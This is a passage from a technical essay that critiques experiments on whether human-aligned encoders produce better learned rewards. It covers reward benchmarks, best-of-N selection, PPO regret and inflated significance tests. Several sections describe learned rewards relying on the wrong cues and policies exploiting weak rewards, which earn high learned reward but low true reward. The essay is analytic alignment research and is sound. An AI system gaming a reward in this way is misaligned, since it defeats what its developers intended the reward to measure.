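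If *S* is 60%, *Z* is 50% and *T* is 96%, this comes to about 10%. If *T* is low, the encoder may lack the feature, or the head may be too simple to extract it. If *T* is high and *S* is low, the feature is available but the head has relied on something else, and rebalancing the encoder toward human judgments should help in this case. A study comparing encoders should report *S* and *T* separately, because dividing by *T* would hide an improvement that raised both.

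The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 of the shifts, chosen because they were varied and because standard fine-tuning generalized badly on them. Mass Mean Shift did best of the seven methods. It takes the difference between the average internal vectors of preferred and rejected responses, and scores new responses by how well they line up with that direction, so it closely resembles a reward head on a frozen encoder. It scored 12% out of a possible 48% or so, while standard fine-tuning scored 4%. Even so, it was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts. Choosing between the two methods by accuracy on familiar data would have favored fine-tuning, which reached 94% there, compared with 86% for Mass Mean Shift.

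The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, because its failures determined which shifts went into the benchmark. Over all the shifts designed to expose particular failures, Mass Mean Shift scored 14% and fine-tuning 9%, while on the others the two methods tied at 7%. An encoder study would have the same bias if the experimenters kept only the shifts on which a standard encoder does badly. Every rival encoder would then look better than it is, whether or not it is human-aligned.

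LLaMA-30B is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date. Larger models generalized better to changed inputs, but on average no better across the shifts designed to expose particular failures, and this pattern still matters for designing encoder studies. If encoders behave the same way, a study that only changes the inputs will be more vulnerable to confounding by scale, which could raise both agreement and generalization.

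### Rewards that rely on the wrong cue

Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on something that accompanies the goal in training but doesn't make an outcome good. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2023), learned rewards made very few errors on held-out preferences but failed on unfamiliar states. Policies trained on these rewards earned high learned reward but low true reward. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information about the state could each make these failures worse.

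Li and colleagues trained a head to prefer a person's caption to one their own model had written for the same image. The human captions were presumably more accurate, but the head learned to distinguish human-written captions from model-written ones. It scored 36% on a benchmark where models had written both responses, below the 50% expected from guessing. When it chose among 16 captions, its choices mentioned objects absent from the image more often than randomly chosen captions did, in all four settings tested.

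Li and colleagues also found that heads fitted on different encoders can have opposite length biases. They fitted heads on two sizes of the same vision-language model, using the same method to generate training pairs. The head's scores fell with response length on the smaller model (a correlation of −0.57) and rose with it on the larger one (0.44). In a benchmark category where length gives the answer away, the smaller model's head scored 97% and the larger model's scored 57%. The two heads also read different layers, so size may not be the reason for the difference. Still, this is good evidence for the premise that similar feedback can yield different rewards on different encoders. Li and colleagues did not test whether agreement with human judgments predicts which encoder gives the better reward.

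Test pairs that differ only in the intended feature are hard to build. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to make them for individual users' preferences. A language model wrote two responses to each question, one that met a particular user's criteria and one that avoided them. Both were meant to be good by general standards. Human raters gave the first kind more than 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria and the second kind less than 1.5. The best reward model chose the response that met the criteria 75.94% of the time in its best subject area.

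In that comparison, the reward models were not given the user's profile, so they should have scored near chance. Most did considerably better. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what individual users want and what people want in general. The preferred responses were also slightly better in general quality, with an average helpfulness of about 4.9, compared with 4.4 for the rejected ones. Part of the score therefore measures general quality. An encoder study can check for this by fitting a head without access to the intended feature. If that head beats chance on the test pairs, some other cue predicts which response is preferred.

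### From ranking pairs to choosing outcomes

Everything so far has used pairwise accuracy. Two other measures are closer to how people use rewards, which is to choose outcomes. In best-of-*N* selection, a policy produces *N* candidates, and the experimenter takes the one with the highest learned reward and scores it by the intended standard. To measure policy regret, the experimenter trains one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then compares how well they perform under the true reward.

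Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, summarize either comparison by the share of the possible gain that survives:

(*J*(learned) − *J*(start)) / (*J*(true) − *J*(start)),

where *J* is average true reward, "start" is the original policy, and the other two labels give the reward used to improve it. They use this ratio as their measure of regret, although a higher value is better.

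The robot with weights 0.4 and 3.6 shows how far this can differ from accuracy. Suppose it is in a room with a blue mug and a red bowl, and 10% of its runs end at the mug, 2% at the bowl and 88% at neither. A person prefers one run to another when only that run ends at the mug. The learned reward gets this wrong only if the other run ends at the bowl, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.88/0.90, or about 98%. But in best-of-*N* selection, the robot picks the bowl if any of the *N* runs ends there.

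| *N* | Chose the mug, learned reward | Chose the mug, true reward | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 4 | 32% | 34% | 0.91 |
| 16 | 59% | 81% | 0.69 |
| 64 | 27% | nearly 100% | 0.19 |
| 256 | 0.6% | nearly 100% | −0.10 |

Accuracy is 98% in every row, but the reward looks useful with 16 candidates and is worse than choosing at random with 256. A study that reports best-of-*N* for a single *N* could therefore reach either conclusion.

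Wen and colleagues also calculate that if a learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a reward with accuracy *A* would deliver sin²(π(*A* − ½)) of its apparent gain, which is half at 75% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. Their actual reward models departed from this curve. For some pairs of learned and true reward, true reward hardly fell as selection became stronger, while for others with similar accuracy it dropped noticeably. This can happen when a learned reward makes the same error every time, as the robot's does in the bowl example, because stronger selection then finds that error more often.

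### How well accuracy predicts what a reward selects

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from one language model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as attempts to learn it. Accuracy had a rank correlation with the share of gain kept of 0.75 under best-of-1,280 selection and 0.61 under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For best-of-*N* on mathematics questions, the correlation with the gain was 0.61 when they measured accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 when they measured it on code.

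In another experiment with best-of-*N*, accuracy correlated less strongly with the outcome when reward models differed in training data than when they differed in backbone (the pretrained network they were built on). This is mildly encouraging for encoder studies, which vary the encoder and keep the feedback the same. But the backbones ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, while the training sets were nested portions of a single collection. Wen and colleagues note that the models trained on different data may have been too similar in accuracy for a strong correlation to appear.

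The same problem affects a more impressive number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, scored 113 reward models on a benchmark in which the model must pick the one correct response out of four. They then used each reward model to choose among 16 answers on seven other tests. The correlation between the two was 0.87. They avoided one form of criterion contamination by checking that no benchmark prompts overlapped with 20 widely used tests. But the 113 models included very weak ones. If a developer's shortlist has a spread of scores only 30% as wide, and the relation is equally noisy throughout, the correlation on that shortlist would be

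0.87 × 0.3 / √(1 − 0.87² + 0.87² × 0.3²) = 0.47.

The results were different with PPO, which Malik and colleagues used to train policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed about equally well, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained by another method. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint across a range of training settings. A careful developer would do the same, but this hides differences in how easily a reward breaks down under long training.

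Some reward models with top benchmark scores produced much worse policies because they were trained from a different starting model than the policy. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. In encoder research, a PPO result can likewise reflect how closely the encoder is related to the policy. If a human-aligned encoder comes from the same model as the policy and the comparison encoder doesn't, the human-aligned one could produce better results for that reason alone, so a fair study needs several policies of different origins.

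None of these experiments collected people's judgments of the resulting policies, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used nine reward models to label training data for copies of one language model, then collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the copies' answers without knowing which copy gave which answer. Four of the nine copies scored no higher than the original model. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences best predicted the votes, and accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted them better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward is weak.

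They report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the votes. With only nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and it doesn't account for the many metrics they tried. The result favours accuracy over the alternatives they tested, but it doesn't show how good a predictor accuracy is.

Li and colleagues found that, for frozen encoders, a head's benchmark accuracy did not predict how much it improved best-of-16 selection across captioning and question answering. In one comparison, a head on an 8-billion-parameter encoder scored 65.8% on the benchmark categories they considered comparable, while a head on a 2-billion-parameter encoder scored 60.2%. On hard questions about images, which head picked the right answer more often depended on the model that wrote the candidate answers. With a small model writing them, the larger encoder's head was right 76.2%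 of the time and the smaller encoder's head 74.2%. With a larger model, the figures were 74.0% and 77.6%, respectively. Each figure comes from a single run of selection, so the exact gaps might differ in another run.

The heads had been trained to rank a real caption above a copy with one inserted error, and they almost always did so when tested. This did not help them find the most truthful of 16 real captions, whose errors were of other kinds. Li and colleagues then retrained a head on the captioning model's own successes and failures, as judged by an automatic checker. This reduced the share of chosen captions that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 percentage points, but the head's accuracy on one reward benchmark fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The gain may not extend to other kinds of accuracy because the same checker supplied both the training labels and the outcome measure, which is a form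 of criterion contamination. This problem does not affect the benchmark result.

### Which outcome suits which claim

A test of the predictive claim should measure how well the reward performs in the developer's planned use. A robotics group that plans to generate 16 candidate movements and execute the best should measure best-of-16 performance with its own policy, since Li and colleagues' results suggest that another policy could reverse the ranking. A group that plans to train a policy should measure regret, averaged over several training runs.

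Testing the incremental claim, that an agreement score adds predictive information beyond accuracy, requires the same outcome and a fair measurement of accuracy as the competing predictor. Accuracy on a random split can't be the outcome, because the same quantity would then be both predictor and outcome, leaving almost nothing for an agreement score to add. Random-split accuracy may also be a poor predictor if every encoder scores above 99%, in which case the study should use a harder accuracy test before concluding that agreement predicts the outcome better.

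The best first test of the causal claim is to compare accuracy before and after the intervention on pairs where the intended feature conflicts with the misleading one, using the same feedback and the same kind of head. This test involves no policy, so the result can't depend on a policy's lineage or on luck in training it. It is also easy to make precise, since an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points with 400 conflict pairs. If accuracy improves, best-of-*N* at several values of *N* can show whether the improvement survives selection. PPO is a poor first test. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, reward models of quite different quality gave equally good policies, so an intervention could improve the reward considerably without changing the policy's score.

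## A direct test: learning human value ratings from fifty actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, came close to testing the whole claim. They measured how well 20 language models agreed with people about the similarity of fifty actions, used each model's similarities to fit rewards, and tested the rewards on actions left out of the fitting. For morality, the models' agreement with people correlated at 0.631 with the rewards' performance on the new actions. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, mostly for reasons that could affect any study of this kind.

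### Predicting a rating from similarities

The actions are short sentences such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". The reward for an action is the average rating people gave it from 0 to 100. The learner predicts unknown ratings from known ones. Its only input about the actions is a kernel, here a table of how similar each action is to every other. The kernel stays fixed, like a frozen encoder, and the small function fitted on it corresponds to the reward head.

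Wynn and colleagues begin with a theoretical argument about Gaussian process regression, a standard way to make such predictions. Let **y** list the known ratings, measured from the middle of the scale. Let **k** list the new action's similarities to the old actions, and let *K* be the table of similarities among the old actions. The predicted rating is

*ŷ* = **k**ᵀ*K*⁻¹**y**.

The new action's predicted rating is therefore a weighted sum of the old ratings, and *K*⁻¹ stops near-duplicates from counting twice. A different kernel changes the values in **k** and *K*, and so changes the prediction. Wynn and colleagues define a learner's error as the gap between its prediction and the one that people's own kernel would give.

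They work this out for two old actions, with every action's similarity to itself set to 1. If the new action has the same similarity *c* to both old ones, and the old ones have similarity *q* to each other, then

*ŷ* = *c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂)/(1 + *q*).

Suppose two old actions are rated 30 and 20 points above the middle, and people's similarities are *c* = 0.5 between the new action and each old one and *q* = 0.25 between the old ones. A learner with these similarities predicts that the new action will be rated 20 points above the middle. If its *c* is wrong by 0.2, at 0.3, it predicts 12 and is off by 8 points. If its *q* is wrong by 0.2 instead, at 0.45, it predicts 17.2 and is off by only 2.8. The error in *c* matters more because *c* affects the prediction directly, while *q* only affects the correction for double counting. Wynn and colleagues conclude that mismatched similarities between old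 and new actions do the most harm.

They connect these errors to an agreement score by treating the entries of each table as independent random numbers with the same mean and variance in both tables. If the tables correlate at ρ, the typical gap between matching entries is √(2(1 − ρ)) standard deviations, which is 0.45 at ρ = 0.9 and 1.18 at ρ = 0.3. Lower agreement therefore always means more error, whereas *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* describes a U-shaped relation.

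Some of the simplifying assumptions remove what matters most for a reward, the ranking of new actions. If a new action is equally similar to every old action, and all new actions share the same *c*, they all get the same predicted rating. Suppose instead that there are two old actions, a good one rated +30 and a bad one rated −30, with similarity 0.2 to each other. If a new action has similarity 0.5 to the good one and 0.1 to the bad one, the learner predicts +15. A learner with those two similarities swapped predicts −15. The simplified formula gives zero for any pair of opposite ratings, so it can't be used to detect this error.

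Wynn and colleagues' conclusion can fail when there are many old actions, although they also say it holds for any number. With *n* old actions, the same algebra gives *c*Σ*y*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*q*). (Their printed formula seems to contain an error, because it does not reduce to their own result when *n* is 2.) If 25 old actions average 20 points above the middle, and *c* and *q* are both 0.25, the prediction is 17.9. Reducing only *c* to 0.05 lowers the prediction by 14 points, while reducing only *q* to 0.05 raises it by 39. Which mismatch matters more therefore depends on the actions.

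A bigger limitation is that error is measured against the predictions of people's kernel, which may themselves be far from the ratings people actually give. If human similarity judgments carry little information about some value, a less human-like kernel could predict ratings of that value better.

### A simulation with the answer in the kernel

Wynn and colleagues first tested the theory on invented actions with random morality scores between −3 and 3. At each step, the learner chose one action from a random set of ten, received a noisy reward centred on the action's score, and updated its predictions. It chose by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each action and picks the action with the highest draw, so the learner sometimes tries actions whose values are still uncertain.

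The learner started with a perfect kernel, the table of similarities between actions. To lower its agreement, Wynn and colleagues replaced the scores of up to 50 actions with random ones and rebuilt the table from the altered scores. Across more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of learner, the correlation between agreement and average reward was 0.65 for Gaussian process regression, 0.71 for kernel regression and 0.75 for support vector regression. Below a certain level of agreement, the learners did worse than plain Thompson sampling, which ignores similarity. An earlier version with 100 actions gave correlations of only 0.37 for kernel regression and 0.48 for support vector regression, so the size of the correlation depends heavily on the set-up.

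The problem with the earlier version is that its kernel was computed from the reward. Two actions with scores *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ had similarity 6 − |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ|. Anyone who knew that one action scored 3 could work out every other score from the table of similarities. For example, an action with similarity 5 to it must score 2. The learners had the same information, although they did not do this subtraction.

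This is criterion contamination, because the predictor is computed entirely from the outcome. Corrupting the kernel both removed correct information about the reward and lowered agreement, so the simulation can't separate their effects. It does confirm that these learners do worse when their kernel misrepresents the reward. It could not test generalization to held-out actions, since the learners could try every action and kept learning throughout.

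### Human ratings and twenty models

For the main experiment, Wynn and colleagues took fifty situations from the justice category of ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios, and rewrote them as actions. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Each person judged 140 pairs, which gave about 23 judgments for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people rated the actions on ten values, with 20 people per value.

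Sixteen of the 20 models were text encoders: 13 from one public collection, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, Doc2Vec, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The other four were versions of GPT, which supplied no vectors, so Wynn and colleagues asked each one to rate how related two actions were, from 0 to 1, and put the ratings in the table. The agreement score was the rank correlation between a model's similarities and people's. It ranged from 0.063 for Doc2Vec to 0.396 for GPT-4, so the comparison includes no highly human-aligned model.

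In each run, the learner spent 1,000 steps on 25 of the actions, again choosing from ten at a time. The feedback had little noise, with a standard deviation of one point on the 100-point scale. Wynn and colleagues then stopped the learning and had the learner choose among the other 25 actions. They repeated this 100 times for each model with different random splits, and the learner used kernel regression.

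The table gives their correlations between agreement and average reward. The fourth column uses agreement only on pairs of one old and one new action. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the *p*-value that the third column's correlation would have if it came from 20 independent models. This is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no relation.

| Value | Learning phase | Held-out actions | Held-out, old–new pairs only | *p* with 20 models |
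|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.360 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.003 |
| Integrity | 0.230 | 0.610 | 0.771 | 0.004 |
| Loyalty | 0.350 | 0.598 | 0.747 | 0.005 |
| Social status | 0.131 | 0.550 | 0.732 | 0.012 |
| Compassion | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.691 | 0.016 |
| Popularity | 0.235 | 0.453 | 0.623 | 0.045 |
| Honesty | 0.075 | 0.405 | 0.601 | 0.08 |
| Fairness | 0.150 | 0.353 | 0.573 | 0.13 |
| Enjoyability | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.496 | 0.34 |
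| Difficulty | 0.130 | −0.241 | −0.063 | 0.31 |

For nine of the ten values, models that agreed more with people gave rewards that did better on held-out actions. Agreement on old–new pairs also predicted performance on held-out actions better than agreement on old pairs alone, as the theory implies. For morality, the correlation was 0.770 for old–new pairs and 0.497 for old pairs. Part of that gap may arise because the old–new score is less noisy, since it uses 625 pairs and the old-pair score uses only 300.

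The results from the learning phase were less clear. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, the more human-like kernels led to slightly more bad actions (those rated below 50), even though average reward was higher. Wynn and colleagues explain that these learners took more actions just under the cutoff and far fewer severely bad ones. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the count of bad actions is a poor measure of safety here.

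### Repeated runs counted as separate evidence

Wynn and colleagues report *p*-values below 0.0001 for nearly all of these correlations, including the 0.13 for social status in the learning phase. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.13 has a *p*-value of about 0.58, and a *p*-value below 0.0001 requires a correlation of about 0.76. If the 100 runs of each model are counted as 2,000 independent observations, a correlation of 0.13 has a *p*-value of about five in a billion. The reported values therefore make sense only if the analysis treated the runs as independent.

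Repeated runs with the same model are not independent evidence about agreement. A hundred runs with GPT-4's similarities give a precise estimate of how well GPT-4's kernel does, but they don't show whether another model with equally high agreement would also do well, because the sample size for that question is the number of models.

If the correlation of 0.631 came from 20 independent models, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.26 to 0.84. Treating the runs as 2,000 observations narrows the interval to between 0.60 and 0.66. With 20 models, the interval for fairness, whose correlation is 0.353, would run from about −0.11 to 0.69, which includes zero. Six of the ten values would be significant at the 0.05 level, but those six results aren't independent, because they share the same models and actions and the values are mostly similar.

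The result for difficulty, −0.241, shows the inconsistency. Wynn and colleagues describe it as not statistically significant, but it would be highly significant with 2,000 observations. If the runs count as independent, the experiment provides strong evidence that agreement hurts the learning of difficulty. Otherwise, it provides little evidence either way, and the support for fairness and enjoyability is equally weak.

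Using single runs also works against Wynn and colleagues, because luck in each run makes the measured reward less reliable, which weakens the correlation. If the reliability of a single run were 0.6, for example, a correlation of 0.631 across runs would correspond to 0.631/√0.6, or 0.81, across model averages. The right analysis would average each model's runs and correlate the 20 averages. This might well give a stronger correlation for morality, and its margin of error would be accurate.

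Even the 20 models are not all independent. The 13 encoders from the public collection fall into four groups by name, which largely reflect how they were trained. Agreement was 0.257 to 0.315 for the four "paraphrase" encoders, 0.257 and 0.265 for the two "distiluse" encoders, 0.203 to 0.230 for the four "all" encoders, and 0.063 to 0.203 for the three "multi-qa" encoders, which learned to match questions with answers. All six encoders in the first two groups had higher agreement than all seven in the other two. Other differences between these training methods could also have produced the differences in reward.

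### How much morality is in the similarity judgments

In the human experiment, one group of people judged how similar the actions were and a different group supplied the value ratings, so one person's mistakes could not affect both. But the two groups presumably shared most of their moral views, and the survey asked only how similar two actions were, so people could decide for themselves what counted as similar.

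Stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and paying for coffee at a café both involve a small sum of money and a shop. Stealing the quarter and picking up illegal items at the post office have little in common except that both are wrong. Suppose people's similarity judgments for stealing put 80% of the weight on the illegal items and 20% on the coffee, while an encoder sensitive to setting puts 30% and 70%. If the illegal items have a moral rating of 10 and the coffee 70, the weighted average predicts a rating for stealing of 22 using people's similarities and 52 using the encoder's. People's similarities give a much better prediction, but only because people had already made a moral judgment about stealing when they compared it with the other actions.

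For this reason, the 25 test actions are less fully held out than usual. The learner got no ratings for them, but the people who supplied the human kernel had compared each one with every action in the learning phase. If those comparisons reflect morality, the kernel contains noisy moral ratings of the test actions. A model's agreement score then partly measures how well the model's similarities track morality, so we would expect the score to predict success at learning morality.

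The pattern across values fits this explanation fairly well. The correlations are highest for morality, integrity and loyalty, and lowest for difficulty and enjoyability, which people have less reason to consider when comparing questions of justice. Fairness is an exception, as it should be near the top. Wynn and colleagues explain the low correlation for difficulty differently, saying that difficulty varies so much from person to person that people have no shared representation of it.

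They also write that the benefit appears even when representations are not directly correlated with the value in question. The averaged ratings and similarities would be enough to test this. One could first check how strongly a pair's similarity depends on the difference between the two actions' moral ratings, then recompute each model's agreement using only pairs with nearly equal moral ratings, say within five points. Agreement on those pairs can hardly reflect morality, so if it still predicted the reward on held-out actions, the case for human-like representations in general would be much stronger.

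This is arguably how human-aligned encoders are supposed to work, since people's similarity judgments contain what people care about and so help a machine learn it. But the similarity survey took 28,000 judgments, whereas rating all fifty actions for morality took 1,000 and would have left no unrated actions to generalize to. Similarity judgments are worth collecting only if the same judgments help a machine learn many values, or if an encoder trained on them also helps with actions that nobody has compared. The experiment gives some support for the idea that they help with many values, but it doesn't test whether the benefit extends to new actions.

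### A random split of similar actions

The 25 test actions were a random half of the fifty, so they differed from the training actions only by chance. The experiment therefore tests learning from few examples, not generalization after a distribution shift. All fifty actions came from one moral category, and the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, as Wynn and colleagues acknowledge.

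Fourteen of the fifty actions start with "Demand" and nine with "Refuse". Many of these are plainly unreasonable, such as demanding a car from an orphanage. A kernel that grouped sentences by their first word could learn that demands are usually bad and do fairly well when tested on a random half of the list.

The list also suggests a harder test. Demanding that the groundskeeper keep the playground landscaped sounds like the bad demands but is harmless. Picking up illegal items at the post office is wrong but contains neither word. Researchers could fit the reward on actions where the wording matches the morality and test it on actions where the two conflict. Fifty actions provide too few such examples, but ETHICS has many more situations.

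### The text-length control

Wynn and colleagues also tried a reward unrelated to values, which was the number of characters in an action's description, rescaled from 0 to 100. They built a kernel for this reward, in which two actions are less similar the more their descriptions differ in length, and compared it with the human kernel.

| Reward | Kernel | Average reward, learning phase | Average reward, held-out actions |
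|---|---|---|---|
| Text length | human | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Text length | length | 80.4 | 44.3 |
| Morality | human | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Morality | length | 44.1 | 51.6 |

In the learning phase, each kernel did better on the reward it suited, which is evidence that the human kernel is not just easier to learn from regardless of the reward. On held-out actions, the human kernel did much better on morality, with 18 immoral choices in 1,000 steps compared with 438 for the length kernel. But it also did slightly better on text length, even though human similarity judgments should contain almost no information about length.

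Wynn and colleagues say that the length kernel is very sensitive to how the actions are split in half. In further runs it usually matched or beat the human kernel, but it did very badly a few times, which lowered its average. These bad runs explain the reversal, but their cause remains unexplained. With this kernel, plain least-squares regression joins known points by straight lines, and the reward rises linearly with length, so the learner should have ranked unseen lengths almost perfectly, except perhaps those longer than any it had tried.

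Another figure also points to a problem with the learner. When it used the length kernel to learn morality, it took 594 immoral actions in 1,000 steps, despite having only 25 actions to choose from and almost noiseless feedback. A program that simply stored each rating would have stopped choosing most of the immoral actions within a few dozen steps. The learner seems unable to correct for a bad kernel even with ample feedback. A reward head that can learn to ignore misleading features would depend less on its encoder, so the experiment may exaggerate how much agreement matters in practice.

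### Moving a model's similarities toward people's

The comparison of 20 models is correlational, but Wynn and colleagues also changed agreement deliberately. They started from each model's similarity table and moved it in steps toward the human one:

*K*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*K*(model) + *tK*(human), with *t* rising from 0 to 1.

If a model gives a pair a similarity of 0.2 and people give it 0.8, the halfway point is 0.5. Performance improved for every model as its agreement with people rose. Since the model, the feedback and the learner stayed the same, this is better evidence than the correlations that agreement affects performance, and it doesn't depend on how many of the models are independent.

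However, all the paths end at the same human table. The human kernel had already beaten every model's kernel, so performance had to be higher at *t* = 1 than at *t* = 0, and the paths only added information about performance in between. It's also unclear what in the human table helped. A good control arm would move each model toward a version of the human table without anything that differences in moral rating could predict. If performance still improved, the benefit would not come from moral judgments reflected in the similarities.

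The intervention also changes a table rather than an encoder, so adding a fifty-first action would require people to compare it with the other fifty. An encoder trained on human judgments could handle the new action without those comparisons, but mixing two tables doesn't test whether its reward would improve.

### Chatbots, and the search for a replication

Wynn and colleagues also tested nine chatbots, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Gemma, by showing them earlier actions with their rewards and having them choose the next action directly. The chatbots chose almost no immoral actions, with most averaging fewer than one per run, so agreement could make little difference. The correlation between agreement and average reward was 0.1. Agreement had a correlation of −0.149 with the squared error of the chatbots' own moral ratings, with a reported *p*-value of 0.0016. That *p*-value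 is consistent with counting all 9 × 50 = 450 ratings as separate data points. If each model counted as one data point, the same correlation would give a *p*-value of about 0.7.

No independent group appears to have repeated the fifty-action experiment. The nearest later work is *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), which trains language models toward a human moral structure. It uses far more data, with 251,334 judgments of everyday actions from the public corpus Social-Chemistry-101. Each action is represented by ten numbers, one per moral category, such as care, harm, fairness or cheating. Each number's size reflects how strongly people judged the action and how much they agreed. The similarity between two actions is therefore calculated from moral ratings, whereas Wynn and colleagues asked people only how similar the actions were. Better moral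 behaviour after this training would be evidence for training on moral judgments, but it would not replicate Wynn and colleagues' finding.

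## Comparing many existing encoders

Wynn and colleagues compared 20 language models, so their results have wide margins of error. Comparing more models could narrow them. Public libraries offer hundreds of ready-made image encoders, so an experimenter can compute an agreement score for each, test each on some task, and correlate the two lists without training any encoders. The correlation can support the predictive claim, but hundreds of encoders provide much less evidence than one would expect from their number.

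### 491 image models

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths made a large early comparison of this kind. They compared 491 models from a library of image classifiers with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people about six sets of pictures. They gave each model three agreement scores. Two were correlations between the model's similarities and people's, one using raw values (Pearson) and the other using ranks (Spearman). The third was triplet agreement, the share of questions of the form "is this picture closer to that one or to the other?" on which the model matches people, where guessing would score 50%.

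Spearman correlation and triplet agreement ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.992. The correlation between Pearson correlation and triplet agreement was 0.824. A finding that holds for all three scores is therefore not much stronger than one that holds for two.

Three of the tests used the models' own classifiers. ImageNet-A contains photographs that most models trained on ImageNet misclassify, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and statues of ImageNet categories, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. The table gives the average accuracy of three groups of models: the five with the highest Pearson scores, the five with scores nearest the average, and the five with the lowest scores.

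| Test | Highest five | Middle five | Lowest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The most human-aligned models did best, but the least aligned ones beat the middle group on every test. The pattern is the same with triplet agreement, though less extreme. On ImageNet-A, the most aligned models scored 44.6%, the middle group 18.4% and the least aligned 30.0%.

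These groups contain only 15 of the 491 models, and the correlations across all 491 are much weaker. After correcting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found correlations between agreement and accuracy of 0.20 to 0.36 on ImageNet-A and 0.07 to 0.19 on the other two sets. (This correction can itself mislead when both measures share a common cause.) To test for a U-shape, they replaced each agreement score with its squared distance from the average score, so that very high and very low agreement both give large values. The correlations between this squared distance and accuracy ranged from 0.11 to 0.24.

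They also tested learning from few examples. They froze each model, fitted a small classifier on its vectors using 1 to 80 pictures from each of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, and tested it on the remaining pictures. Agreement had a weak positive correlation with accuracy when there were few examples, and the correlation faded as the number grew. This fits the earlier argument that a human-like encoder should help most where feedback is scarce. Squared distance from average agreement predicted accuracy much better than agreement itself. The effects were weaker on handwritten digits. ImageNet accuracy hardly predicts one-shot learning of digits either, with a correlation of 0.07 compared with 0.68 for CIFAR-10, a set of everyday objects and animals. Recognizing digits may depend on features that training on ImageNet does little to develop.

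All of these outcomes are classification accuracy, and no model learned a reward. Sketches remove colour and much of the texture, so they can expose a classifier that relied on those cues. But these classifiers learned their categories from the large ImageNet training set, whereas a reward head may have to learn from a few hundred comparisons that fit several different goals. The CIFAR-100 test is closer to reward learning because it fits a small function on frozen vectors from little data. However, it has no distribution shift, and the right label for a picture of a dog, unlike the right reward, doesn't vary from person to person.

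### The argument for a U-shape

Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted the U-shape from information theory. They imagine that Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. Alice tells Bob where it belongs by answering triplet questions, such as whether it is closer to the mug or to the glass. She answers according to her own representation, and Bob interprets her answers in his. If the two disagree on a share ε of such questions, each answer is like a bit sent down a noisy line that flips it with probability ε. The useful information per answer is the capacity of that line,

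*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε),

and Bob needs at least 1/*C* times as many answers as he would if they agreed perfectly. At 90% agreement he needs 1.9 times as many, at 70% he needs 8.4 times as many, and at 60% he needs 34 times as many. At 50% the answers tell him nothing. Below 50% they become useful again, because if Bob knows that most of them are wrong for him, he can reverse them all. At 10% agreement he again needs only 1.9 times as many.

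Class labels can be converted into triplet answers, so the same reasoning should apply to a model that learns categories from labels. Models whose triplet agreement is furthest from 50%, in either direction, should need the fewest labels.

The lower half of this argument does not apply to the classifiers in the experiment. A logistic regression fitted on one picture of a dog gives high dog scores to pictures whose vectors are near that picture's vector. If an encoder placed pictures of dogs far from each other and close to pictures of other things, the regression would do badly, because it has no step that reverses the similarities.

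The argument also treats disagreements as random flips, although real ones tend to cluster. An encoder might agree with people about animals but not about vegetables. Its overall agreement would be mediocre, yet it could still learn to recognize a new breed of dog from a few pictures.

The results for ImageNet-A raise a further doubt. In their appendix, Sucholutsky and Griffiths prove a separate theorem for adversarial examples, which they define as objects that maximize the disagreement between person and model. Under this theorem, robustness improves steadily with agreement instead of following a U-shape. Yet on ImageNet-A, the test meant to measure this robustness, the low group beat the middle group by 20 points. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that classification error is a crude proxy for disagreement and may reintroduce the U-shape. That is possible, but the U-shape might have some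 other cause, since it also appears where the main theorem does not predict one.

### Is the low group low enough?

The theorem's lower arm begins below 50% triplet agreement, so the low group confirms it only if those five models fall below that line. If similarities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of *r* between a model's similarities and people's corresponds to triplet agreement of about

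½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

This is below one half only if *r* is negative. An encoder that captured no information about the pictures would have an *r* of about zero. To get a negative *r*, an encoder would have to give high similarity to the pairs that people consider least alike.

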